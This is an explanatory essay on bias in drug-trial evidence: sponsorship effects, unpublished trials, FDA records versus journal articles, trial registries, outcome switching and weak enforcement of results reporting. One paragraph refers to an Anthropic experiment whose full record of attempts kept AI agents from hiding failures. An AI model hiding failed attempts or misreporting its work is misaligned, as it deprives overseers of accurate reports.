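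For example, in trials of the antidepressant paroxetine (Paxil) that involved its maker, 47% of patients on the drug responded, compared with 31% on placebo, a lead of 16 percentage points. In the other trials, 25% responded on paroxetine and 23% on placebo, a lead of 2 points. The sponsorship effect for this pair is the difference between the two leads, 14 points. Patients on placebo also did better in the sponsored trials, so the two sets of trials weren't identical, but comparing the leads removes anything that raised both groups' response rates by the same amount.

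Over all the pairs, a drug's measured benefit was 0.17 standard deviations higher when its maker was involved (standard error 0.052, 95% confidence interval roughly 0.07 to 0.27). This sponsorship effect was about half of a drug's average advantage over the placebo or the weakest treatment in its trial, which was only 0.35 standard deviations. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to rank first in its trial, on a base of 39%.

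The size of the effect depends on the method of estimation and the trials included. Adjusting for how long the drug had been on the market lowers it to 0.14, and giving larger trials more weight lowers it to 0.10. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09, which Oostrom couldn't distinguish from zero. It is 0.27 for drugs tested against a placebo and 0.12 for drugs tested against each other. It is 0.25 for pairs of treatments where every trial had industry funding and 0.16 for pairs where at least one trial had no industry funding, perhaps because rival companies influenced results in opposite directions.

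This study is observational, because nobody assigned the sponsors at random. A company might, for example, run its trials of the same pair in hospitals that monitor patients more closely. But the design rules out the most obvious innocent explanation, that companies pay for trials of better drugs.

### Trial design or missing trials

A sponsor can influence the evidence through a trial's design or, afterwards, through what it publishes. Oostrom tested the first possibility with the features she could measure, including the dose, the length of the trial, the number of patients, and their age, sex and initial severity. She estimated how well each drug should do given these features, then checked whether sponsored trials had more favourable ones. The features accounted for only 4% of the sponsorship effect.

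That estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from −38% to 45%, so the measured features could still explain almost half of the effect. Oostrom also had no data on some things that might matter, such as patients' other illnesses or their willingness to keep taking the pills.

Her evidence for publication bias starts with 77 trials never published in a journal, whose results she could obtain. For sponsored drugs, a result one standard deviation better was associated with a 15-percentage-point higher chance of publication. For unsponsored drugs, the difference was 3 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This gap suggests that sponsors do much of the selecting, since the two figures would probably be closer if journals were rejecting unimpressive results regardless of who paid for the trial.

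How much of the sponsorship effect unpublished trials explain depends on how many there are. Adding the 77 known ones reduces the effect by 20%. There are probably many more, because Oostrom's data had results for only 23% of the 163 relevant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. If there are actually four times as many unpublished trials as the known 77, the effect falls by about 50%. If the data, including those 77, cover only a quarter of all trials, and the missing trials all resemble the known unpublished ones, the effect falls by about 90%.

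Oostrom concludes that publication bias explains most of the effect, which is consistent with the smaller effect among preregistered trials. She calls her calculation back-of-the-envelope, and the higher estimate requires counting each known unpublished trial 19 times. Some registered trials may also never have finished. Publication bias is the best-supported explanation, but only the first 20% comes directly from observed results.

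A proposer can therefore mislead people without falsifying any measurements. Even if all 14 of Wyeth's trials were honest, readers would get the wrong idea if Wyeth had run others and not published them, and checking the published trials more carefully wouldn't correct it.

### Estimates from the rest of medicine

The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers on trials of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than other studies to report favourable efficacy results (risk ratio 1.27, confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 other studies favoured the treatment, about 64 out of 100 industry-sponsored studies would. Industry-sponsored studies were also more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions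 (risk ratio 1.34), and their conclusions agreed with their own results less often.

The industry studies looked as good as the others or better on the usual measures of quality. The reviewers found no difference in how the studies randomised patients, how completely they followed them up or how selectively they reported outcomes. Industry studies had satisfactory blinding 25% more often. The reviewers concluded that there is an industry bias that standard checklists for risk of bias can't explain. This isn't very surprising, because a checklist applies to one study at a time. It doesn't cover any other trials the sponsor ran, and a trial that compares a drug with a weak alternative can pass every item.

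But the Cochrane ratios can't show that sponsorship caused the difference, because the two groups of studies tested different treatments against different comparators. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* (2022) found that 85% of industry-funded trials had a positive primary outcome, compared with 67% of the others. The gap shrank to 14 percentage points among trials that compared a biologic with another treatment, and to 9 points among those that compared one with placebo or no treatment. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 trials had no industry funding, so the tests could easily have missed a real difference.

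Newer studies deal with this by comparing trials within the same meta-analysis, which pools trials that address the same question. They report a ratio of odds ratios, and a ratio below 1 means that commercially funded trials show larger benefits. For example, if independent trials show that a drug multiplies the odds of a heart attack by 0.80, a ratio of 0.90 means that commercial trials would show 0.72 (0.80 × 0.90).

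Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight such studies covering 2,725 trials. The overall ratio was 0.95 (confidence interval 0.85 to 1.06), so they couldn't rule out that funding makes no difference. The ratio was 1.06 in studies that looked only at who paid, and 0.88 in studies that looked at the risk of the funder influencing the trial, where the interval (0.79 to 0.97) excluded 1. They had planned this split in advance, which makes the result more credible, but they say it needs confirming. If it holds up, the degree of control the company has over the design, analysis and reporting matters, and money alone may do little harm.

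*Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, describes a larger database of 4,936 trials. A preliminary analysis of about a fifth of the database gave a ratio of 0.90, with an interval of 0.84 to 0.96. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, a 2023 study of cardiovascular trials, found a ratio of 1.01, but it had little chance of detecting a difference because industry had funded 88% of the trials.

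These figures suggest a modest effect across medicine, and perhaps a larger one in psychiatry. That would make sense, because an observer's rating of somebody's mood is easier to influence than a blood test result or a death count. The comparisons rely mostly on trials whose results reached a meta-analysis, so they may understate the effect of unpublished results.

The philosophical critique *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?* (Roig-Loscertales, 2026) goes further and argues that funding bias isn't a distinct kind of bias. It argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism by which industry money produces a systematic error, and that it is unfair to stigmatise research because of who paid for it. The point about mechanism has some merit, because if Oostrom is right, sponsorship works largely through publication bias, which researchers already recognise as a separate bias.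 But a reader who has only the published trials is misled either way, and the name for the mechanism matters mainly because it affects which remedy is likely to work.

### What the FDA held and what journals printed

Oostrom had to guess at many of the missing trials. That isn't necessary for trials that a company runs to win approval in the United States, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives the results whether or not a journal publishes them.

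Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) obtained the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients, and searched for a journal article to match each trial (*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*). Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated this for four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, in a follow-up with almost the same title.

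| FDA's verdict and what journals printed | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **FDA judged the trial positive** | 38 | 15 |
| Published as positive | 37 | 15 |
| Not published | 1 | 0 |
| **FDA judged it negative or questionable** | 36 | 15 |
| Published as not positive | 3 | 7 |
| Published as positive | 11 | 2 |
| Not published | 22 | 6 |

Of the 51 published trials of the older drugs, 48 (94%) reported positive results. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials (51%) were positive. The 23 unpublished trials included more than a quarter of all participants.

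The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, but by less. The effect size, which is the average difference between drug and placebo measured in standard deviations, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published figure was therefore 32% higher overall, and between 11% and 69% higher for individual drugs.

Turner and colleagues' figures show two sources of this inflation. Using the FDA's results for only the published trials gives an effect size of 0.37. Leaving out the unpublished trials therefore accounts for about 0.06 of the inflation, and the remaining 0.04 comes from journal articles that reported better results than the FDA had for the same trials. In all 11 trials that journals presented as positive against the FDA's verdict, the primary outcome named in advance had not been statistically significant. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it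 less prominence than a more favorable result.

Researchers can also make a result look better by changing which patients they count. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* cites a review of antidepressants in which the published analyses were mainly "per protocol", meaning they left out patients who quit. Regulators require an "intention to treat" analysis, which includes them. Suppose 100 people start a drug, 30 quit because it isn't helping, and 35 of the other 70 recover. The recovery rate is 35% by intention to treat and 50% per protocol.

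### Whether the newer drugs did better

All 15 positive trials of the newer drugs appeared in journals as positive, but only 7 of the 15 negative trials appeared as negative. That is a large improvement on the older drugs, for which the figure was 3 out of 36 (4 out of 37 in the 2022 paper). Of the 24 published trials of the newer drugs, 17 (71%) looked positive, compared with 50% of the trials in the FDA's files.

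Inflation of the effect size fell from 0.10 for the older drugs to 0.05 for the newer ones. The newer drugs also had a smaller effect in the FDA's data, 0.24, so inflation as a share of the FDA's figure fell from 32% to about 21%. All of the newer drugs' inflation came from vilazodone and desvenlafaxine. For the two newest, levomilnacipran and vortioxetine, the effect sizes in the journals almost exactly matched the FDA's.

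A published result can mislead even when every trial is mentioned, as happened with two of the desvenlafaxine trials. Both failed on their primary outcome. They appeared only in a single article, which pooled them, used a different method for handling patients who dropped out, and reported a significant benefit in the abstract. The separate results came several pages later. When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials, the effect size was 0.10 (p = 0.27), so pooling alone wouldn't have made the result significant.

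The inflation for the newer drugs disappears under a stricter rule that counts only the doses the FDA clearly approved, but this rule makes the journals look better than they should. The FDA approves doses partly based on which ones succeeded in the trials, so the rule removes many of the unpublished failures.

The cause of the improvement is unclear. Between the two groups of drugs, journals began to require trial registration, Congress passed a law on reporting results, and companies faced lawsuits and embarrassing publicity, including from the 2008 paper. The newer trials were also about three times as large. With only four drugs, much of the difference could arise because one or two companies changed their practices.

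### Why the published record can't repair itself

A complete file matters more because statistical checks on the published trials can fail to reveal what is missing. The most common check is a funnel plot, which sets each trial's result against its precision. Small trials should scatter evenly around the average, so a gap on the unfavourable side suggests that some are missing. *Impact of Reporting Bias in Network Meta-Analysis of Antidepressant Placebo-Controlled Trials* applied this check to the published trials of the 12 older drugs. The plots showed no asymmetry for any of them, although 60% of sertraline trials and 67% of bupropion trials had unpublished results.

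*External anchors reveal target-population effects hidden by published clinical-trial evidence* (Dan, Nakano and Hoshino, 2026) tested several corrections on a different collection of antidepressant trials, which includes 12 comparisons that other researchers had recovered from unpublished sources. The effect size was 0.31 in the published trials and about 0.25 with the recovered comparisons included. Applied to the published trials alone, one standard correction gave 0.03, close to no effect, and another gave 0.35, which is further from 0.25 than the uncorrected 0.31.

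Their own method, which also uses the placebo groups' results to help infer which trials are missing, did better. It gave an estimate of 0.22, but the confidence interval (0.15 to 0.30) covers almost everything from half the published effect to nearly all of it. The benchmark is also uncertain, since a simpler way of pooling all the trials gives 0.285. Methods like this are a poor substitute for having the missing results, but they may be useful when those results can't be recovered.

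### How the FDA comes to hold a complete file

The FDA's file is complete because companies must register trials before anyone knows the results. If a company intends to use a trial to support an application for approval, it must register the trial with the agency, and the plan must state exactly how the researchers will collect and analyse the data. When the company later applies, it must report what those methods found. The FDA's reviewers can therefore see if a registered trial has no results or if its primary outcome has changed.

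The company also gives the FDA the raw data for each patient, and the agency's statisticians run their own analyses to see whether they get the same answer. This protects against errors within a trial and choices that make the drug look better. It depends on the earlier registration because the FDA can't reanalyze a trial it has never heard of.

All of this works because the company can't sell the drug without approval. The company also bears the burden of proof. In their study of delayed and refused applications, Sacks, Shamsuddin and Yasinskaya explain that some fail because the drug performs inadequately and others because the information isn't good enough to decide. A company therefore gains nothing by leaving the reviewers uncertain. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends a complete response letter listing every deficiency, such as inadequate data or a lack of efficacy, according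 to the policy research group IFP.

The file covers only the trials a company runs to get a drug approved, but most of the trials in Oostrom's sample took place after approval. Companies run these later trials partly to produce marketing material, and the FDA has less control over them. The evidence doctors read once a drug is on the market may therefore be less complete than the evidence used to approve it.

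Anthropic's August experiment had something like the first part of this system. Its frozen papers and full record of attempts kept agents from hiding failures. A laboratory can do this far more easily than a regulator can, as long as the agents can't run experiments outside the recorded system. But Anthropic made the agents, kept the record, and decided what to publish from it.

### How often the FDA's review changed the conclusion

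Journal articles on 11 of the 51 published trials of the older drugs reached conclusions that conflicted with the FDA's, compared with 2 of 24 for the newer drugs. These are the best available figures for how often a reader would have drawn a different conclusion from the journal article than from the FDA's review of the same trial.

These figures don't show how often the FDA's statisticians caught a mistake in what a company told the agency. In most of these cases, the company may have given the FDA the correct, disappointing result for the primary outcome, while the journal article emphasised something else. So the figures are better evidence for fixing the outcome in advance and requiring companies to report every result than for reanalysing the raw data.

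The reanalysis itself sometimes matters. Experts quoted by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation, describe a pattern in which major trials meet their primary outcome, and then the FDA's analysis of the primary data reveals "critical risks or methodological flaws". They argue that ordinary peer review isn't stringent enough to vet complex raw data. They give cases but no rate, and it would be useful to know how many of the FDA's reanalyses simply confirm the company's figures.

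A complete file doesn't guarantee a strict decision, either. When the FDA approved vilazodone in 2011, it had two positive trials and five negative ones, and the negative ones remained unpublished. Suppose a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in its favour in any one trial. The chance of two successes in two trials is 0.06% (0.025²), but the chance of at least two in seven is 1.2%, about 20 times higher. That is still small, and some of the failed trials used doses that the FDA didn't go on to approve, so the decision may well have been reasonable. But the FDA knew about all seven trials, whereas a doctor searching the journals would have found two. The effect size was 0.16 in the FDA's data and 0.28 in the journals.

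### Criticisms of the FDA

Fees from drug companies pay for a large part of the FDA's drug reviews, and critics have long worried that this makes the agency too accommodating. Turner's comparisons can't show whether it does, because they use the FDA's verdicts as the standard for judging the journals. If the agency was too lenient about what counts as a positive trial, the true share of positive trials for the older drugs would be below 51%, and the journals would have exaggerated the results even more.

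The FDA sometimes reverses its refusals. It turned down elamipretide, a drug for a very rare genetic disorder called Barth syndrome, after raising concerns about the p-values and the outcomes the company had measured. Soon afterwards it granted the drug accelerated approval, as the Good Science Project's *FDA and Improved Transparency* recounts. The quick reversal alone doesn't show whether the agency gave in to pressure or reconsidered the evidence for patients who had few other options.

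The more common complaint is about secrecy. For years, when the FDA refused to approve a drug, only the company saw the letter. The FDA now discloses these letters, but it still doesn't publicly acknowledge that a new application exists, and the Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (2026) urges it to do so. Even when the agency releases its files, they may be incomplete. *Initial Severity and Antidepressant Benefits* (2008) requested everything the FDA could release on six antidepressants. The FDA left out the average changes in patients' scores for nine trials, and in all nine the drug had not done significantly better than placebo.

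Secrecy of this kind can lead to deaths. *The Big Data Regulator Rebooted*, a law review article, describes a case in which evidence didn't reach doctors or patients because outside scientists couldn't access the data. An FDA official later estimated that tens of thousands of people died as a result. The public has to trust that the FDA read its file properly, much as readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic have to trust METR about the evidence Anthropic redacted.

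## Trial registries and switched outcomes

The FDA learns about a trial before the results exist, but it keeps much of that information confidential. A public trial registry, a website where researchers describe a trial before it starts, gives everyone else some of the same protection. Outsiders can see that a trial took place even if the results were disappointing and nobody published them. They can also see which outcome was supposed to decide the trial, so they can catch outcome switching, where a sponsor reports different outcomes from the ones it named in advance without disclosing the change.

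### What an entry contains

The largest registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. The US National Library of Medicine runs it in collaboration with the FDA. An entry gives the trial's title, design, timeline, primary outcomes, eligibility criteria, locations and sponsor. When the trial is over, the sponsor is supposed to add the results, including side effects and a statistical analysis of each outcome. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) points out that the entry doesn't have to include a full plan for the analysis and usually doesn't. A sponsor can name the change in a depression score after eight weeks as its primary outcome and still decide later how to count the patients who dropped out.

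Two rules persuaded most researchers to register their trials. In 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which sets policy for many major journals, made registration a condition of publication. Researchers had to register trials starting on or after July 1 by the time they enrolled the first patient, and they had until September to register trials already under way.

Congress followed in 2007 with a law that covers most trials of FDA-regulated products, except the earliest, small-scale ones. The sponsor or lead researcher must register the trial and then submit results within 12 months of collecting the last data on the primary outcome. The share of trials registered on time rose to about 80%.

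Unlike the journals' rule, the law allows registration up to 21 days after the first patient joins, so a sponsor can lawfully name its primary outcome after the trial has started. This probably makes little difference in a two-year blinded trial, but in a six-week trial without blinding, the researchers could watch half of some patients' treatment before committing to an outcome.

Sponsors can also edit an entry at any time, and they often do, mostly to add detail. The main page shows only the latest version, though the registry keeps every earlier one a few clicks away. Someone who compares an article with only the main page could find that they match even if the sponsor had changed the primary outcome the week before.

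### Heart trials before and after 2000

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published in 2000 or later, only 2 (8%) did. All of the later trials were registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones were.

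Kaplan and Irvin considered several explanations and found registration the most convincing. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after), so comparison with effective alternatives is unlikely to explain why newer trials looked worse. Journals' preference for positive results is also an unlikely cause, since nearly all trials of this size get published. The strongest evidence for registration is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose their main result afterwards, these 12 trials might have looked like successes.

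But registration coincides exactly with the later period, so the study can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Approvals of new heart drugs were falling, which may mean researchers had fewer good candidates to test. Ordinary care may also have improved, leaving less room for a new treatment to help.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if it was registered before publication, which could be years after it started. In their list, 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened. Many of the investigators must have chosen their primary outcomes before they could register there, so registration can't be the reason they chose those outcomes in advance. It could still have discouraged them from switching outcomes later.

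Easier targets in the earlier trials don't account for the fall. About half of those trials judged success by something like blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, whereas only four of the later ones did. But among the trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21. The study is weak evidence, though, about how much of the change came from registration.

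### The jump at the significance threshold

Decker and Ottaviani compared trials registered on time with trials registered late. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that reach statistical significance. If nobody p-hacks or hides weak results, about as many results should just miss the 5% threshold as just pass it. A sudden jump in the number of results at the threshold suggests that someone pushed results over it or left out those that fell short.

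To look for a jump, they converted each p-value into a z-score:

z = −Φ⁻¹(p / 2)

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The z-score is roughly the observed difference divided by its standard error. For the hypothetical blood pressure pill, a difference of 3 points with a standard error of 1.5 gives a z-score of 2. A p-value of 5% corresponds to a z-score of 1.96.

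The data were 10,120 p-values for the primary outcomes of 4,810 drug trials. Researchers had registered 3,604 of the trials by the start date and the other 1,206 later. Among the late registrations, results that just reached statistical significance were about 54% more common than results that just missed it. The preregistered trials showed no significant jump at that threshold. Secondary outcomes, which matter less to a drug's prospects, showed no jump in either group, as one would expect if people manipulate results mainly when they have something to gain.

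The jump came mostly from trials that registered after more than a tenth of their duration had passed. In any trial longer than about seven months, that is later than the law's 21-day grace period allows. So the grace period may do little harm in long trials, and the bigger problem is probably people who ignore the deadline.

Careful researchers may be more likely both to register on time and to report honestly. The preregistered trials generally had better safeguards: 58% had a committee monitoring the data, compared with 46% of the others, and they were more likely to blind patients and investigators. Decker and Ottaviani adjusted for these features and then compared trials from the same sponsor, and the difference between preregistered and other trials remained. This is much better evidence than the heart trials provide, although a sponsor's late registrations could still come from its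 less careful teams.

The test detects only some kinds of manipulation. Suppose a sponsor measures ten outcomes and presents the best one as primary. The z-scores it reports will be too high, but they won't pile up just above 1.96, because picking the largest of ten numbers doesn't favour values near that threshold. The smooth distribution for preregistered trials is therefore good evidence that few sponsors nudged borderline results above 1.96, but much weaker evidence that they kept to their original outcomes.

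The sample also leaves out most trials. Of the completed or terminated trials that Decker and Ottaviani considered, only 43.5% had any posted results, and only 9.5% had a usable exact p-value. Three quarters of the trials in the sample were preregistered, compared with 44% of those with no posted results. Decker and Ottaviani expect p-hacking to be worse in the trials they couldn't analyse.

### Why later trials succeed more often

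An unusually high success rate doesn't necessarily indicate manipulation. Companies usually test a drug's efficacy first in a small phase II trial and then in a larger phase III trial, to which the FDA gives most weight. *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results* (Adda, Decker and Ottaviani, 2020) found that 45.7% of the primary results in industry's phase II trials were significant, compared with 70.6% in phase III. In trials led by universities and public agencies, about 35% were significant in both phases.

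Companies might be manipulating the results that matter most to them, or they might be dropping drugs that do badly in phase II, which saves money and spares patients from pointless trials. To measure the effect of this selective continuation, Adda and colleagues matched phase II trials to later phase III trials of the same drug for the same condition. They estimated how the chance of continuing depended on the phase II result. They then weighted each phase II result by its estimated chance of continuing and calculated what share of results would be significant if selection were the only factor.

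| Sponsor | Rise in significant results from phase II to phase III | Rise left unexplained by selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest drug companies | 21.9 percentage points | 3.4 points |
| Smaller companies | 25.8 percentage points | 18.4 points |

The 3.4 points that selection does not explain for the largest companies were not statistically significant, so selection can account for nearly all of their rise. Selection explains less than a third of the rise for smaller companies, which were more willing to continue after a weak phase II result. Only the smaller companies' phase III trials had a statistically significant jump at the 5% threshold. Adda and colleagues suggest that small companies have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose.

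These figures rely on the assumption that a drug will do as well in phase III, on average, as a similar drug did in phase II. That could be wrong in either direction. Drugs chosen for their good phase II results were partly lucky and should do somewhat worse in phase III. But phase III trials are usually larger, which makes a real effect easier to detect.

### Evidence for and against registration

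Oostrom, who compared the same psychiatric drugs with and without their makers' involvement, also checked whether the journals' 2005 rule made a difference. A maker's involvement raised a drug's measured benefit by 0.22 standard deviations before the rule and by about 0.07 after it, a statistically significant difference. When she split the trials by preregistration instead, the effect was 0.19 for trials that weren't preregistered and approximately zero for those that were. This second difference is less certain, since it was significant only at the 10% level.

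Oostrom is cautious about the cause. The preregistered trials took place about ten years later than the others, and attitudes to secrecy were changing in the meantime. The 2007 law also began to push companies to report results. The sponsorship effect fell gradually, which would fit either a rule that researchers were slow to adopt or a gradual change in norms.

Other researchers have found little or no benefit. Decker and Ottaviani cite a 2015 study by Fang, Gordon and Humphreys, which found no evidence that the journals' rule had reduced publication bias in medicine. In economics, Abrams, Libgober and List studied a random sample of randomised trials and found that registering with the American Economic Association made no difference to signs of p-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues found the same for trials in leading economics journals, except that studies with a complete analysis plan showed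 significantly less p-hacking.

The difference may arise because a registry entry commits the researcher to less than a full analysis plan does. Registration is optional in economics, and the field has fewer standard outcomes than medicine, so an entry may leave plenty of room to choose a flattering measure later. But economists who write full plans may also be more careful in other ways, so this explanation is only plausible.

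The finding by Fang and colleagues is easier to understand, because registering a trial doesn't make anybody publish it, as the many missing trials in Oostrom's study show. On balance, registration probably reduces p-hacking in drug trials, and the best evidence is the comparison of trials from the same sponsor. Its effect on publication bias is much less clear.

### Checking 67 trials in five journals

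None of these studies shows directly whether researchers report the outcomes they promised. Finding out requires comparing each article with the trial's plan. In 2015 Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, a team based at Oxford, did this in *COMPare* for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They wrote to the journal whenever they found an undeclared discrepancy.

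All five journals were publicly listed as endorsing CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting trials. CONSORT requires authors to report every outcome they specified in advance, and to disclose and explain any changes to outcomes made after the trial starts.

For each trial, the team looked for a protocol (the detailed plan of the trial) dated before the first patient enrolled. Only 29 of the 67 trials had one available. For the rest, the team used the last version of the registry entry from before the trial started. One researcher compared the planned outcomes with those in the article, another checked the work, and a senior colleague repeated it. Assessing each trial took between one and seven hours.

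The researchers had named 97 primary outcomes in advance. The articles correctly reported 74 of them (76%), included four but not as primary outcomes, and omitted 19. They correctly reported only 55% of the secondary outcomes. Authors also added new outcomes and declared only about 14% of them as new, which left 365 undeclared, or 5.4 per trial.

A typical trial in this group had about 14 outcomes specified in advance, primary and secondary combined. If a drug has no effect and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of 14 shows a significant result in the drug's favour is about 30% (1 − 0.975¹⁴). Real outcomes tend to be correlated, which lowers the chance, but adding new ones after the trial raises it again. A reader who doesn't know which outcome came first can't judge how surprising a good result is.

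Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that called for a letter. The letters followed a template and kept to the facts, without commenting on the authors' motives. Journals published 23 of them.

| Journal | Trials checked | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
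| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

*The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, but after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* published its two letters only as online comments, though it issued a formal correction to one trial. The *BMJ* had only three trials in the sample, so its low score on primary outcomes doesn't mean much.

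The 87% figure makes the problem sound worse than it probably was, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to require a letter. The *New England Journal of Medicine* misreported at most one primary outcome but its trials prompted 20 letters, so at least 19 of those letters must have concerned only secondary or added outcomes. It is more worrying that about a quarter of all primary outcomes were not correctly reported, in journals that doctors rely on heavily and that had publicly committed to the rule.

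Goldacre and colleagues didn't measure how often the changes made a treatment look better, but a 2015 review they cite gives some idea. It covered 27 studies of outcome switching, and in the median study 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the eight studies that examined the effect on statistical significance, switching favoured significant results in half of the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see all the outcomes the researchers had measured.

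The team published its working for every trial, which allowed readers to point out two outcomes that it had coded wrongly. One of them appeared in the article under a very different description. The team also added two measures to its own study after starting and declared them, as CONSORT requires trials to do.

### The editors' defence

The editors' replies, which *COMPare* reproduces, include some reasonable objections. The *Annals* editors wrote that, in their long experience, outcomes chosen in advance can be "suboptimal or wrong". They said that prespecification matters but that "it is not an altar at which to worship". They accused the team of assuming that people can design a perfect trial from the outset and that any later change is a sign of bad science.

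Trial plans sometimes need to change. Suppose researchers plan to compare deaths after one year, but far fewer patients die than expected. They might decide to count heart attacks as well, since otherwise the trial would have little chance of detecting a benefit. If they decide this before seeing which group is doing better, the change doesn't favour either treatment.

But this objection doesn't apply to Goldacre and colleagues, whose complaint was that readers couldn't tell that outcomes had changed. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, and they didn't judge whether the reason was good. Researchers who switched from counting deaths to counting both deaths and heart attacks would have passed if they had said so.

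*Annals* also objected that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and said it relies mainly on protocols. The team had also used protocols wherever it could find one from before the trial began. When a protocol and a registry entry from the same period disagree, it is hard to say that either one establishes which outcome was prespecified. For one *Annals* trial, the team found three different sets of prespecified outcomes, in two registries and a protocol. Vague or contradictory entries are a good reason to doubt both the team's comparison and the trial itself.

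Other replies are harder to defend. The *New England Journal of Medicine* said it didn't have space to report every secondary outcome, although the articles in the study reported hundreds of unplanned outcomes. *JAMA* wrote that inaccuracies in registry documents were more of an issue for those overseeing the registries. It also wrote that it carefully checks for discrepancies between the protocol and the manuscript, but 4 of the 22 primary outcomes in its trials were not correctly reported.

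The *New England Journal of Medicine* also denied ever requiring authors to comply with CONSORT, although it was on the list of endorsing journals. It added that any interested reader could compare the article with the protocol and the registration. That is true, and the journal deserves some credit for it, since protocols were available for 19 of its 22 trials. But a check takes up to seven hours, and it makes little sense to expect thousands of doctors to each do one when a journal could do it once before publication.

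The editors' best argument is that many discrepancies are trivial. *Annals* reviewed the articles and found nothing that would change the interpretation of the trials. That may well be correct for most of the 58, and a journal can't print a letter about every missing secondary outcome. But the argument doesn't explain why a journal would let authors drop a primary outcome without disclosing it, and the editors could easily have asked them to add a sentence declaring the change.

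### Overdue results and fines nobody pays

The 2007 law gives the FDA much stronger powers than a journal has. When results are overdue, the FDA can first send the sponsor a warning called a pre-notice, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. If the sponsor doesn't fix the problem within 30 days of the formal notice, the FDA can fine it more than $10,000 for each day the results are overdue, or over $3.6 million for a year's delay.

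Many sponsors still don't report. The FDA (2026) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. On March 30 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. The law firm King & Spalding noted in *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) that the agency didn't disclose the period it had examined, so the 29.6% figure is hard to compare with earlier ones. It is much lower than the 56.5% in Decker and Ottaviani's data, but those data include many trials that the law may not cover.

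The formal warnings are rare by comparison. By April 2026 the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*, reported that it sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

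As of July 2026 the FDA had apparently never imposed a fine. In its *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices and penalties, the column for the amount was empty for all eight recipients. The notices may have some effect, since the list shows a response letter in six of the eight cases, about three and a half to ten months after the notice. But a sponsor with overdue results had little reason to expect a notice.

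The FDA's leniency is partly deliberate. Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the agency to issue fines and publish its pre-notices. The FDA agreed to publish the pre-notices but refused the request for fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. In its reply to the petition, the FDA (2024) insisted that it takes its enforcement role seriously. There is a case for leniency, since many late reporters are academics with small budgets who may need only a reminder. It is harder to justify for a company hiding a failed trial.

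*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, a website from the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, lists overdue trials and ranks sponsors. The institute set it up because the FDA wasn't publicly tracking compliance. The site can embarrass sponsors but can't force them to report their results.

Europe seems to have a similar problem. *Key Finding* (Pkhakadze, 2026), a short news item about new enforcement measures from the European Medicines Agency, reports that only 48% of European trials post results within the legal deadline. A trial that posts its results a month late counts as a failure, so the figure can't be compared directly with the American one.

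Sponsors report results much more reliably when the FDA has asked for a particular study. When it approves a drug, the agency often requires further studies or gets the company to commit to them. RAPS's *Study* (2026) describes research which found that companies completed these studies for nearly nine out of ten of the drugs examined, and that most of the results became public. These companies aren't typical sponsors, because they already have a drug on the market and a continuing relationship with the regulator. Still, the contrast suggests that people report more reliably when a specific official is waiting for the answer.

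### What a registry achieves without enforcement

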